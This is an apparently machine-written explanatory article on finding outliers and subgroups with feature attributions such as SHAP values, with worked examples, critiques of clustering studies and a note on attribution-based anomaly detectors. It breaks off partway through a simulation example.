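# Finding outliers and subgroups with model explanations, and when the findings are spurious

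## What are attributions, outliers and subgroups?

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019) studied an image classifier that recognised some horse photographs by a source tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag. When they grouped the classifier's explanations by similarity, the photographs it had recognised by the tag formed separate groups.

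The explanations were attributions, which are scores that divide the credit for a prediction among the things that went into it. A machine-learning model takes in features, such as the pixels of a picture or a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction. Some attribution methods score the features, and others score the training examples the model learned from. An analyst with scores for thousands of cases can pick out the largest scores to look for odd cases or errors in the data. The analyst can also group cases with similar scores (attribution clustering) to look for kinds of case that the model handles differently. Whether either approach is reasonable depends on what the scores measure, which is often not what one would expect.

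### Feature attribution and SHAP values

A feature attribution is a score for how much one input feature contributed to one prediction. For a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, the obvious score for feature $i$ is $\beta_i x_i$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that this score compares the case with an imaginary one in which feature $i$ equals zero, and zero may not be a meaningful value for that feature. Every feature attribution compares the case with some baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a good deal.

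For models in which features interact there is no single coefficient to read off, and the usual solution comes from game theory. Suppose a company's profit depends on which employees turn up for work. The Shapley value pays each employee the profit they add on arriving, averaged over all the orders in which the staff might arrive. Put features in place of employees and the formula for feature $i$ is

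$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $D$ is the set of all $d$ features and $S$ is a set of features already known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, and the bracket is what changes when $i$ joins them.

The value function $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. To estimate it, the analyst takes a background sample $E$, a set of reference cases that stand in for whatever is unknown:

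$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{b \in E} f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

To compute $v(S)$, we keep the case's own values for the features in $S$, replace all the others with the values of a background case $b$, run the model, and average the predictions over the background sample. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named feature attributions of this type SHAP values. The SHAP values of a case always add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction $v(\emptyset)$.

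A two-feature model from Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, is small enough to work through by hand. The model gives a patient a risk score of 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. In the background sample the four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, so with nothing known the expected score is $v(\emptyset) = 20$. Now take a patient who has both symptoms. Knowing only about the fever, the expected score is 40, since half the background cases have a cough; knowing only about the cough, it is again 40; knowing both, it is 80. With two features there are two orderings, each with weight one half:

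$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac12(40-20) + \tfrac12(80-40) = 30, \qquad \phi_{\text{cough}} = \tfrac12(40-20) + \tfrac12(80-40) = 30$$

The 60 points above the average split evenly. (When Lundberg and colleagues showed this model to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points as they saw fit, an equal split was the most popular answer.)

A patient with a fever and no cough scores 0. The expected score falls to 0 once we know the patient has no cough, and the same calculation gives 10 for the fever and −30 for the missing cough. The fever therefore gets 30 points in one patient and 10 in the other, although the fever and the model are the same. A feature's SHAP value depends on the other features, so comparing it across patients is less simple than it looks.

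Researchers also disagree about how to fill in the unknown features. The formula above uses the interventional version, which draws them from the background sample without regard to the known ones and estimates what happens if someone sets the features by hand. The conditional version draws them only from cases with similar known features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional version and used the interventional version as an approximation that holds when features are independent.

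Interventional and conditional Shapley values can disagree about a feature that the model never uses. In a small example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), the model's output is simply $x_1$, and $x_2$ is a second yes-or-no feature that usually equals $x_1$. Suppose the two match nine times in ten. When both equal 1, the prediction is 0.5 above the average. The interventional method attributes all of that difference to $x_1$, whereas the conditional method attributes 0.3 to $x_1$ and 0.2 to $x_2$, because knowing $x_2$ helps predict $x_1$. Chen and colleagues cite a real case in which conditional Shapley values gave body mass index high importance in a mortality model that did not use it.

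Researchers disagree about which version to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the interventional version for almost every use because the conditional one confuses association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of values that never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both. For finding out whether a model handles groups differently, the interventional version seems the better starting point, because it gives exactly zero to any feature the model doesn't use. It is also the more common version and the one in the Python package shap.

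### Relevance maps and influence

For an image, feature attributions form a relevance map, with one score per pixel or region. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which computes such a map by passing a neural network's output backwards through its layers. The method divides the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron $j$ among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed ($z_{ij}$ for neuron $i$), so that $R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$. If a neuron has relevance 6 and two inputs that contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive 4 and 2. The relevance in every layer therefore has the same total, and the pixel scores add up to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. This conservation rule does not determine the map by itself.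 Bach and colleagues give an example of a division that obeys the rule but is useless for most purposes, because every input gets the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count as evidence against the prediction.

Influence is a score for training examples instead of features. It estimates the effect of one training example on a model's parameters or on a prediction. Roughly, it measures how much the model's answer would change if that example had been missing from the training data. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea to statisticians who wanted to know which data point was changing their regression line. The direct way to measure influence is to retrain the model without each example in turn, but this takes so much computation for large models that people use estimates instead. Self-influence is the influence of a training example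 on the model's loss (its error) on that same example.

### Outliers, subgroups and differential treatment

An outlier is a case far from the bulk of the data in its inputs, its label or its attributions. A patient aged 104 is an outlier in the inputs. An outlier in the label may have ordinary inputs but a strange recorded outcome. In an illustration that Hammoudeh and Lowd reproduce, the points follow the line $y = 2x$ except for one at $x = 5$ with $y = 1.2$, where the line would give 10. An outlier in the attributions is a case whose scores lie far from those of other cases. A single feature attribution or influence score far out in the tail is an attribution extreme.

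These need not coincide. If a model gives no weight to a feature, that feature's SHAP value is zero, however unusual the feature's value is. Conversely, if a decision tree has a tiny branch for one mislabelled training case, it will return an extreme score, with extreme attributions, for any later case that lands in that branch, even one with an ordinary age and blood pressure. An unusual outcome alone is also not enough to identify its cause. *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022) starts from buildings whose energy use differs sharply from a model's prediction, and notes that the model may be poor or the reading may be an outlier. Hammoudeh and Lowd list measurement error, labelling error, deliberate tampering and rare but genuine cases as sources of anomalous training examples.

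A subgroup is a set of cases that one can describe without mentioning their attributions, such as women over 60 or photographs with a source tag. Defining subgroups by their attributions would be circular, because cases that an algorithm has grouped by their SHAP values will differ in their SHAP values. A cluster becomes interesting when someone can describe its members in other terms. In a simulation in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025), the SHAP values of a single class fell into two clusters. In the raw data, cases in one cluster had a positive first feature and a negative second one, and cases in the other had the signs reversed.

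Differential treatment means that the model responds differently to the same change in input, depending on the group. We can test for it by making the same change to two cases that differ only in their group and comparing how much the predictions move. In the fever model, adding a fever raises the score from 0 to 80 for a patient with a cough but leaves it unchanged for a patient without one, so the model treats the two groups differently in this sense. The term doesn't imply that the model's response is unfair or medically wrong.

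### Three explanations of an extreme or a cluster

Suppose a model predicts a recovery score for patients at two clinics, A and B, from the dose of a drug and perhaps the clinic. An analyst computes the SHAP value of the dose and finds −4 for a patient at A and +4 for a patient at B. The drug seems to lower the score for patients at A and raise it for patients at B. Three different situations produce these SHAP values.

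| Explanation | Rule for the score | Patients and background sample | SHAP value of dose (A, B) | Effect of 1 mg more (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs under a common rule | 2 × dose at both clinics | 4 mg at A, 8 mg at B; background mean 6 mg | −4, +4 | +2, +2 |
| Differential treatment | −4 × (dose − 6) at A, +4 × (dose − 6) at B | 8 mg at both; background mean 6 mg | −4, +4 | −4, +4 |
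| Artefact of the method | 2 × dose at both clinics | 6 mg at both; background mean 8 mg for A, 4 mg for B | −4, +4 | +2, +2 |

Lundberg and Lee showed that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its value minus the background mean. This gives the common-rule figures, 2 × (4 − 6) and 2 × (8 − 6). An extreme input therefore gets an extreme attribution even when the model applies the same rule to everyone. A common rule can still be a bad one, as with the horse classifier, which also answered "horse" when the source tag was pasted onto a photograph of a car.

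The calculation for differential treatment takes one more step. If the background sample has equal numbers from each clinic and a mean dose of 6 mg at both, knowing only the dose or only the clinic leaves the expected score at 0. Knowing both moves it to −8 at A and +8 at B, and the Shapley formula splits this change evenly between dose and clinic. Differential treatment is the only one of the three situations in which an extra milligram changes the two patients' scores differently, and so the only one in which the model applies a different rule to a group.

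In the artefact, the patients and the rule are the same, but the analyst has compared each patient with a different reference group. Subtler versions of this mistake are easy to make. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with an all-zeros reference case. If the data code men as 0, the attribution for a man's gender is 0; if they code men as 1, the attribution is −10, for the same man and an equivalent model. Correlated features can cause a different problem. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reports an experiment that clustered models, not cases, by their attributions. These clusters were barely visible in the predictions; clustering the models by predicted probability gave a single cluster in 97 of 100 splits of the data. One possible reason is that when two features carry overlapping information, models fitted with different settings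 can divide the weight between them differently and still make much the same predictions.

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) use the word "treatment" differently in *Beyond Demographic Parity*. They define equal treatment as attributions that are statistically independent of group membership. One of their examples shows that a model can violate this definition while applying the same rule to both groups. The model is $f = x_1 + x_2$, so adding 1 to $x_1$ adds 1 to the prediction for anyone in either group. In one group $x_1$ varies around 2 and $x_2$ around −2, and in the other group the two features swap roles, so the predictions have the same distribution in both. But with a background sample that pools the groups, the SHAP value of $x_1$ averages +2 in one group and −2 in the other, which violates equal treatment as they define it. Mougan and colleagues subtract each group's own mean,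 and the resulting distributions still differ, though only in shape.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and holds that if a second classifier can guess people's group from their attributions better than chance, this "proves that the model is treating groups differently". It proves only that the attributions differ, which can happen just because the groups have different inputs. The worry behind the definition is reasonable, since a hiring model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, leaving no gap in the final scores, and an auditor may well want to know. But attributions depend on both the model's rule and the people it is applied to, so the auditor needs another step to find out which is responsible for the difference.

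That step requires running the model on altered inputs, because the response cannot in general be inferred from the attributions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show this in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, using a model of heart disease. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, the SHAP value of age seemed to rise with age. But when they varied only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age rose. The SHAP values of the other features also depend on age, and they had moved in the opposite direction. A feature's SHAP value tracks the response exactly only in an additive model, where each feature makes its own separate contribution. Altered inputs can also fall outside the training data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. For example, if clinic A never gives more than 5 mg and clinic B never less than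 7, the data contain no patient at A on 8 mg.

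## What does an extreme feature attribution say about a case?

An analyst with SHAP values for a thousand patients usually starts by sorting. Sorting the patients by the size of one feature's score puts the most unusual scores at the top. Sorting the features is harder because each has a thousand scores, which the analyst has to reduce to one number. Most people use the mean absolute SHAP value, as Zargari Marandi (2024) notes in *ExplaineR*, which introduces an R package for plotting and clustering SHAP values. *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, about children with sepsis, is a typical example. An analyst looking for outliers can instead rank features by their maximum, the largest score each one gets in any single case.

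### Mean and maximum

The two rankings can differ widely because features with the same mean can have very different maximums. For example, with 1,000 cases, feature A might have a score of size 0.1 in every case, while feature B has a score of size 10 in ten cases and 0 in the rest. Both have a mean size of 0.1, but B's maximum is 100 times A's. If the scores are in log-odds, a common scale for classifiers, a score of 0.1 moves a prediction from 50% to only 52.5%, while a score of 10 moves it to above 99.99%. The equal means therefore hide B's large effect on ten predictions.

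But the maximum depends on a single case, so it can change a lot from one sample to the next. It would also still be 10 if B had only one such case instead of ten. A plot with one dot per case avoids the choice, since it shows both how large the scores are and how many cases have them.

It also matters which cases go into the ranking. Zargari Marandi's package ranks features using only the cases that the model classified correctly, on the grounds that this measures the features' real importance and not just their effect on the model. If the model got all ten of B's cases wrong, B would drop to the bottom of that ranking with a score of zero. That seems like a bad outcome for someone hunting outliers, who would want to look at exactly those ten cases. (The package does mark wrong predictions in its plots and lets the user look up individual cases.)

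### Rare, large effects on the risk of death

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found features like B in real data. They trained a model of the risk of death on 14,407 people from a US health survey of the early 1970s, with 79 features per person. By 1992, 4,785 of them had died. The SHAP values are in units of log hazard, so an extra 0.7 roughly doubles a person's risk of dying at any given time.

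Age had the largest effect on average, followed by sex. Being a man instead of a woman added about 0.6, the same as being seven years older. Blood protein ranked far lower on average effect, but it had a very large effect on the predicted risk for some people with high levels. Many of the other medical measurements also had small effects for most people and large effects for a few. These rare large effects always raised the predicted risk. Lundberg and colleagues say this is because there are many ways to die abnormally early when a measurement is out of range, but few ways to live abnormally long.

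A long tail of attribution scores might mean that the model has a special rule for the people in the tail, but it can also come from a long tail of blood protein readings.

### When an extreme score is only an extreme input

In the clinic example, a linear model's score for the dose was the weight times the distance from the background mean. To derive this formula for any linear model, let $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, and write $\bar x_j$ for the mean of feature $j$ in the background sample. When we know only the features in $S$, the expected output uses the case's own values for those features and the means for the rest:

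$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j \bar x_j$$

Adding feature $i$ to $S$ replaces $\beta_i \bar x_i$ with $\beta_i x_i$ and changes nothing else. The change is the same whichever features we already know, and the Shapley weights add up to 1, so

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \bar x_i)$$

(The conditional version gives this result only if the features are independent; the interventional version gives it in any case.)

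In a linear model, sorting cases by the size of a feature's score gives the same order as sorting them by the feature's distance from its mean, so the analyst could have found the same outliers without a model.

The scores are still useful for comparing features, because the weight converts blood pressure and blood protein into the same units and shrinks the scores of features that the model hardly uses. A large score therefore identifies an unusual input that affects this model's output, but it doesn't show that the model has applied an unusual rule.

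### When equal scores come from different rules

Now take a model with an interaction, $f = x_1 x_2$. Let $x_1$ have a mean of 0, and let $x_2$ be an independent yes-or-no feature that equals 1 in 5% of cases. With nothing known, the expected output is 0. Knowing only $x_1$, it is $0.05\,x_1$; knowing only $x_2$, it is again 0, because $x_1$ averages to 0; knowing both, it is $x_1 x_2$. Averaging over the two orderings gives

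$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.05\,x_1 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 x_2 - 0) = (0.025 + 0.5\,x_2)\,x_1$$

| | $x_2 = 1$ (5% of cases) | $x_2 = 0$ (95% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | $x_1$ | 0 |
| SHAP value of $x_1$ | $0.525\,x_1$ | $0.025\,x_1$ |
| SHAP value of $x_2$ | $0.475\,x_1$ | $-0.025\,x_1$ |
| Effect of raising $x_1$ by 1 | 1 | 0 |

A case with $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 = 4$ gets the same score for $x_1$, 0.1, as a case with $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 = 0.19$. If $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 1, its value in the first case is very unusual but has no effect on the prediction, while its value in the second case is ordinary but fully determines the prediction.

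In this model the largest scores do identify the right group, since nearly all of them belong to cases with $x_2 = 1$, but the scores alone can't establish this. A second model, $f = 0.025\,x_1$, applies the same rule to every case. If the same 5% of cases had values of $x_1$ 21 times as large as before, their scores would be $0.025 \times 21 = 0.525$ times the old $x_1$, and everyone else's would be 0.025 times the old $x_1$. Every case would get the same SHAP value for $x_1$ as it did under the interaction model, so no ranking or threshold applied to these scores could distinguish the two models.

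To tell them apart, the analyst can plot the scores against the input. The second model gives one line with slope 0.025, and the interaction model gives two, with slopes 0.525 and 0.025. The analyst can see from the two slopes that there are two rules, but the slopes don't equal the model's actual responses, which are 1 and 0. In models with many related features, the slope across patients can even have the wrong sign, as it did in Günther and colleagues' heart disease model, so it is still worth changing the input and rerunning the model.

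The mortality model contains a real example. Lundberg and colleagues found that, among the many people in the survey with a recorded blood pressure of 180 mmHg, the SHAP value of that reading ranged from 0.2 to 0.6. The same reading therefore multiplied the hazard by about 1.2 for some people and about 1.8 for others. Age, rather than the reading itself, explained most of the difference, with high blood pressure adding more risk for younger people.

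They checked this with SHAP interaction values, which split a feature's score into a main effect and a share for each pair of features. For $f = x_1 x_2$, the main effect of $x_1$ is $0.05\,x_1$ in every case, and the interaction adds $0.475\,x_1$ when $x_2 = 1$ and subtracts $0.025\,x_1$ when $x_2 = 0$. When Lundberg and colleagues removed the interactions from the scores in their 2018 model of the same survey, people with the same blood pressure had nearly the same score. They suggest that high blood pressure may be less surprising in older people, and that it may take time to cause fatal complications. This is much better evidence than a long tail that the model treats groups differently, because the people being compared have the same blood pressure and the groups can be described by age rather than by score.

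### When the method creates the extreme

A case can also get a large score when neither its input nor the model's treatment of it is unusual. Suppose two yes-or-no features always agree, and half of the cases have both. A model returns 0 for every real case but 100 for the combination $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, which never occurs. For a case with both features, when only $x_1$ is known, the interventional method fills in $x_2$ from the background sample and creates this combination half the time. The expected output is therefore 50 when only $x_1$ is known, and 0 when only $x_2$, both or neither is known. The interventional SHAP values are +25 for $x_1$ and −25 for $x_2$, whereas the conditional values are both 0.

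*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) argues that an attribution is invalid if it relies on synthetic inputs like these, because the model's behaviour there is irrelevant or inapplicable. This seems right for explaining why this patient got this prediction, but too strong for assessing what the model might do next year, when a new clinic could send patients with that combination. In either case, an analyst who finds large scores with opposite signs on two correlated features should suspect the attribution method first.

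### Detecting anomalies by their attributions

Lundberg and colleagues used abnormal attributions as an automatic alarm for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, with data on 147,000 procedures. They computed SHAP values for the model's loss instead of its prediction, so a positive score means a feature made the prediction worse. As a test, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The overall error showed no sign of the swap, because few procedures took place in those rooms, but the score for room 6 rose clearly from negative to positive.

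The same plots revealed two problems that nobody had planted. The score for general anaesthesia spiked because a broken link in one hospital's records had left the anaesthesia field blank. The score for a heart procedure rose slowly because new equipment and staffing had made the procedure faster, and the model's old estimates no longer fitted. The researchers could see from the scores which feature to look at, but they had to go back to the hospital to find the cause.

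Other detectors use the scores within a single image. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is designed to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model. It sets each pixel to zero in turn and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. These scores were more spread out in adversarial images than in natural ones, even when the images looked identical to a person. Yang, Chen and colleagues conjecture that this happens because attacks push images into an unstable region of the model.

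Yang and colleagues measured the spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. A few extreme pixels would not change this number, so the warning sign is a disturbance across the whole map rather than a few extreme attributions. The full detector also computes scores for neurons in the middle layers and combines the spreads with a logistic regression fitted to 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 natural images. The researchers compared it with three detectors that use the network's internal features directly.

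The table gives the share of adversarial images that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of natural images. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, searches for a very small alteration. FGSM is a faster, cruder attack.

| Attack in the test | Attack in the detector's training | ML-LOO | Mahalanobis distance | Local intrinsic dimension | Kernel density and uncertainty |
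|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | C&W | 86% | 57% | 55% | 1% |
| FGSM | FGSM | 82% | 4% | 29% | 4% |
| FGSM | C&W | 4% | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| C&W, low confidence | C&W, mixed confidence | 12% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The first two rows are impressive, but the other two are much less so. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that their detector transfers to unknown attacks holds for two of the attacks they tried, where a detector trained on C&W still caught 72% and 82%, but it nearly fails on FGSM. The attacks were also designed to fool the classifier, not the detector. Even at the 86% detection rate in the first row, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Among 100,000 images of which 100 are adversarial, the detector would catch 86 and wrongly flag about 1,000.

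*GAIA* (2023) applies a similar idea to out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. It uses gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if one unit inside the network changed slightly. Many of these gradients are exactly zero for familiar images, but far fewer are for unfamiliar ones. One version of the detector computes the share of non-zero gradients in each channel and combines the shares into a single score. The detector needs no extra training and no examples of unfamiliar images.

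The usual error rate for such detectors is the share of unfamiliar images they accept when set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. On CIFAR-10 this averaged 27% for ReAct, 29% for the Mahalanobis distance and 64% for GradNorm, an earlier method that also uses gradients. Compared with advanced competing methods, *GAIA* reports a reduction of 23.10% on CIFAR-10 and 45.41% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. These are probably percentage points, in which case its detector accepted only a few per cent of the unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10.

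These detectors are several years old, and some more recent work flags unusual inputs in other ways. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, measure how far an input has to move before the model changes its answer. They report an error rate of 25.80% on CIFAR-10, which they describe as in line with the state of the art, and 13.79% on CIFAR-100, which they describe as better than the state of the art. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) computes a relevance map for each scan but doesn't use it to decide which scans to reject. It rejects a scan if the network's internal features are far from those of every known class, or if the prediction is too uncertain. This is only one system, but keeping the map separate from the rejection decision is sensible because a relevance map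 can look normal on a scan the model should have rejected.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses attributions to compare whole datasets instead of flagging single cases. It trains a second classifier to tell the attributions of new data from those of the training data, and if the classifier succeeds, the two distributions differ. If the model and the background sample stay the same, the difference must come from the new inputs. An advantage over testing the inputs directly is that a change in a feature the model never uses won't be flagged, at least with interventional SHAP values.

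## How does clustering SHAP values find subgroups in tabular data?

Sorting cases by one score at a time misses groups that are unusual only in their combination of scores. For example, a model might give two patients the same risk, one mostly because of age and the other mostly because of blood pressure, even if neither has an extreme score on anything. To find such groups, an analyst can treat each case's SHAP values as coordinates, one per feature, and look for cases that lie close together. Lundberg and colleagues proposed this in 2018 and called it supervised clustering, because the outcome labels used to train the model also influence the clusters.

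### The procedure

The analyst starts with an ordinary table that has one row per case and one column per feature, and then goes through five steps:

1. Train a model to predict an outcome, such as a diagnosis.
2. Compute the SHAP values of every case. This gives a second table of the same shape, with contributions in place of the original values. If there are several classes, each feature gets one SHAP value per class, so 39 features and three classes give 117 numbers per case.
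3. Optionally, compress these numbers to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that draws a map and tries to keep each case near its closest neighbours.
4. Run a clustering algorithm on the SHAP values or on the map.
5. Go back to the raw features and describe what the members of each cluster have in common.

Three clustering algorithms are common in step 4. With k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters in advance. The algorithm places that many centres, assigns each case to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its cases, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Hierarchical clustering starts with each case as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, and the analyst decides where to stop. HDBSCAN groups cases in dense regions and leaves the rest unassigned. It determines the number of clusters from the data, although that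 number also depends on its settings.

In the second step, the SHAP values of training cases can reflect noise that the model has memorised. In *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, Justin Lin and Julia Fukuyama avoid this by dividing the data into parts and computing each part's SHAP values from a model trained on the other parts. They repeat this with new divisions and average the results.

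### Why not cluster the raw data?

Clustering needs a distance between cases, and raw features rarely give a sensible one. Suppose a model of high earnings adds 0.05 to the log-odds for each year of age and 0.0001 for each dollar of investment profit. In raw units, a 30-year-old with no profit is 30 away from a 60-year-old with no profit and 1,000 away from another 30-year-old with a $1,000 profit. These distances become 1.5 and 0.1 in SHAP values, because every SHAP value is in the units of the model's output, here log-odds.

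Dividing each feature by its standard deviation would also get rid of the units, but it would leave irrelevant features at full strength. SHAP values shrink them. In a linear model, the SHAP value is $\beta_i(x_i - \bar x_i)$, so the background means cancel when we compare two cases $x$ and $y$, and the squared distance between them is

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|^2 = \sum_i \beta_i^2\,(x_i - y_i)^2$$

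For a linear model, clustering the SHAP values is the same as clustering the raw data after multiplying each feature by its weight, so a feature with zero weight has no effect on the clusters. In a non-linear model, SHAP values can do more than rescale the features, and cases that are evenly spread in the raw data can end up in separate clusters.

The shrinking can also remove real groups. Lin and Fukuyama used data on 2,422 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. On a map of the raw data, people with normal cognition fell into two groups according to how many copies they had of APOE e4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. The SHAP values put both groups in one cluster, because the gene contributed about equally to the predictions in each. This is what you'd want when looking for groups that matter to the diagnosis, but the same two groups might matter for an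 outcome the model wasn't trained to predict.

### The census example

Lundberg and colleagues demonstrated the method on a standard census dataset. They trained an XGBoost model to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. XGBoost adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers then computed SHAP values for 2,000 people, ran hierarchical clustering on those values, and labelled several of the groups by the features that defined them.

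Lundberg and colleagues describe the clusters as groups of people with "similar reasons for making money". More accurately, the model's predictions for the people in each cluster have similar explanations. They couldn't check the clusters against true groups, because nobody knows whether this dataset has any.

Instead, they measured how much of the variance in the model's output the clusters explained. $R^2$ is the share of the total variance accounted for by using each group's mean output as the prediction for all its members. For example, if four people have outputs of 1, 2, 7 and 8, the groups {1, 2} and {7, 8} give an $R^2$ of 0.97, while {1, 8} and {2, 7} give 0. As the groups merge, $R^2$ falls from 1, with every person in a separate group, to 0, with everyone in one group. A good clustering should keep it high for as long as possible.

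The SHAP clusters did better on this test than clusters based on Saabas values, which come from an older attribution method for tree models that considers only one ordering of the features. They also did better on a second dataset, where a model predicted Alzheimer's patients' cognitive scores from 200 measures of gene activity.

This is decent evidence for preferring SHAP values to Saabas values, since both add up to the prediction and neither has a built-in advantage. But it is very weak evidence that the subgroups are real. Cases with nearly the same SHAP values must have nearly the same output, because the output is the sum of those values plus a constant. An analyst could get an even higher $R^2$ without SHAP values, by sorting people by predicted income and cutting the list into slices.

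### Tests on data with known groups

Testing whether the method recovers real groups requires data in which the groups are already known. In *Clusters in Explanation Space*, Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019) took datasets with several known classes, merged the classes into two labels, and trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) to predict only those two labels. They then clustered the SHAP values and checked whether the original classes reappeared.

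Schulz and colleagues' most realistic dataset came from the Cancer Genome Atlas and records the activity of 60,498 genes in about 8,500 people with cancer. The tumours belong to six types, which differ in how the immune system responds to them. The researchers merged three types into one label and the other three into a second, so the model was trained without any information about the types within each label.

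When a bank's model flags a transaction as fraud, an employee has to check it, and many of the alarms are false. In *On the Suitability of SHAP Explanations for Refining Classifications*, Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues (2022) asked whether clusters of SHAP values could separate the false alarms from the true ones. They used k-means on three public datasets and one from the bank BGL BNP Paribas, and they knew which alarms were false.

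Both teams measured success by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if the clusters match the true groups exactly and about 0 if they match no better than chance. The table gives their results without dimensionality reduction.

| Study | Data | True groups | Raw features | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz and colleagues | Synthetic | 16 classes | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Schulz and colleagues | Photographs of clothes | 10 kinds of clothing | 0.00 | 0.61 |
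| Schulz and colleagues | Brain scans | 4 age groups | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Schulz and colleagues | Gene activity in tumours | 6 immune types | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Arslan and colleagues | Census incomes | True and false alarms | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Arslan and colleagues | Home-equity loans | True and false alarms | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Arslan and colleagues | German credit | True and false alarms | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Arslan and colleagues | Bank fraud | True and false alarms | 0.05 | −0.02 |

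The cancer result is impressive. Compressing the SHAP values with t-SNE, a mapping method similar to UMAP, raised the score a little further, to 0.73, compared with 0.28 for compressed raw data. The method worked much less well on the brain scans, which is not apparent from the average gain of 0.45 that Schulz and colleagues report. They merged the youngest and oldest quarters of the participants into one label, and clustering the SHAP values barely separated the two groups.

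Their design also favours the method. The two labels are built from the hidden classes, so a model that learns to recognise each class will predict the labels well. The subtypes of a real disease might differ in ways that don't help distinguish patients from healthy people, and SHAP values would shrink those differences. Schulz and colleagues also don't specify whether their scores cover all the hidden classes or only those within one label. If the scores cover all of them, part of the gain comes from separating the two labels, which the model had already learned to do.

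Arslan and colleagues conclude that the SHAP clusters are better than the raw ones. This is true on three of their four datasets, but on the bank's own data the SHAP values did worse. All the scores are also so close to zero that the clusters would be of almost no use for sorting alarms. The weak results aren't very surprising, because a false alarm is a case to which the model gave a high score, so its SHAP values add up to much the same total as those of a true alarm. Different features pushed the hidden tumour types towards the same label, but false alarms needn't differ from true ones in this way.

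The same team had more success with rules, which are simple conditions that select a set of cases. They measured each rule by its lift, which is the share of false alarms among the cases it selects divided by the share in the whole dataset. In the German credit data, the ten best rules for false alarms had an average lift of 11.1 with SHAP values and 4.3 with raw features. In the census data, the lift was only slightly higher with SHAP values, at 1.45 compared with 1.43 for raw features.

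Chance may explain much of even the German result. The highest lift there was 42.4, and if that rule selected only false alarms, then false alarms made up one case in 42, or at most 24 of the 1,000 loans. With either kind of feature, the search returned more than 4,800 rules for false alarms, and among so many rules some will fit two dozen cases well by accident.

### Two routes to the same class

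The simulation in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, where one class split into two clusters, is another test with known groups. Lin and Fukuyama drew 1,500 cases with ten features, each spread evenly between −5 and 5. Two scores determine the class:

$$f_1 = 4x_1x_2 + 4x_1 + 4x_2 + \dots \qquad f_2 = 4x_1x_2 - 4x_1 - 4x_2 + \dots$$

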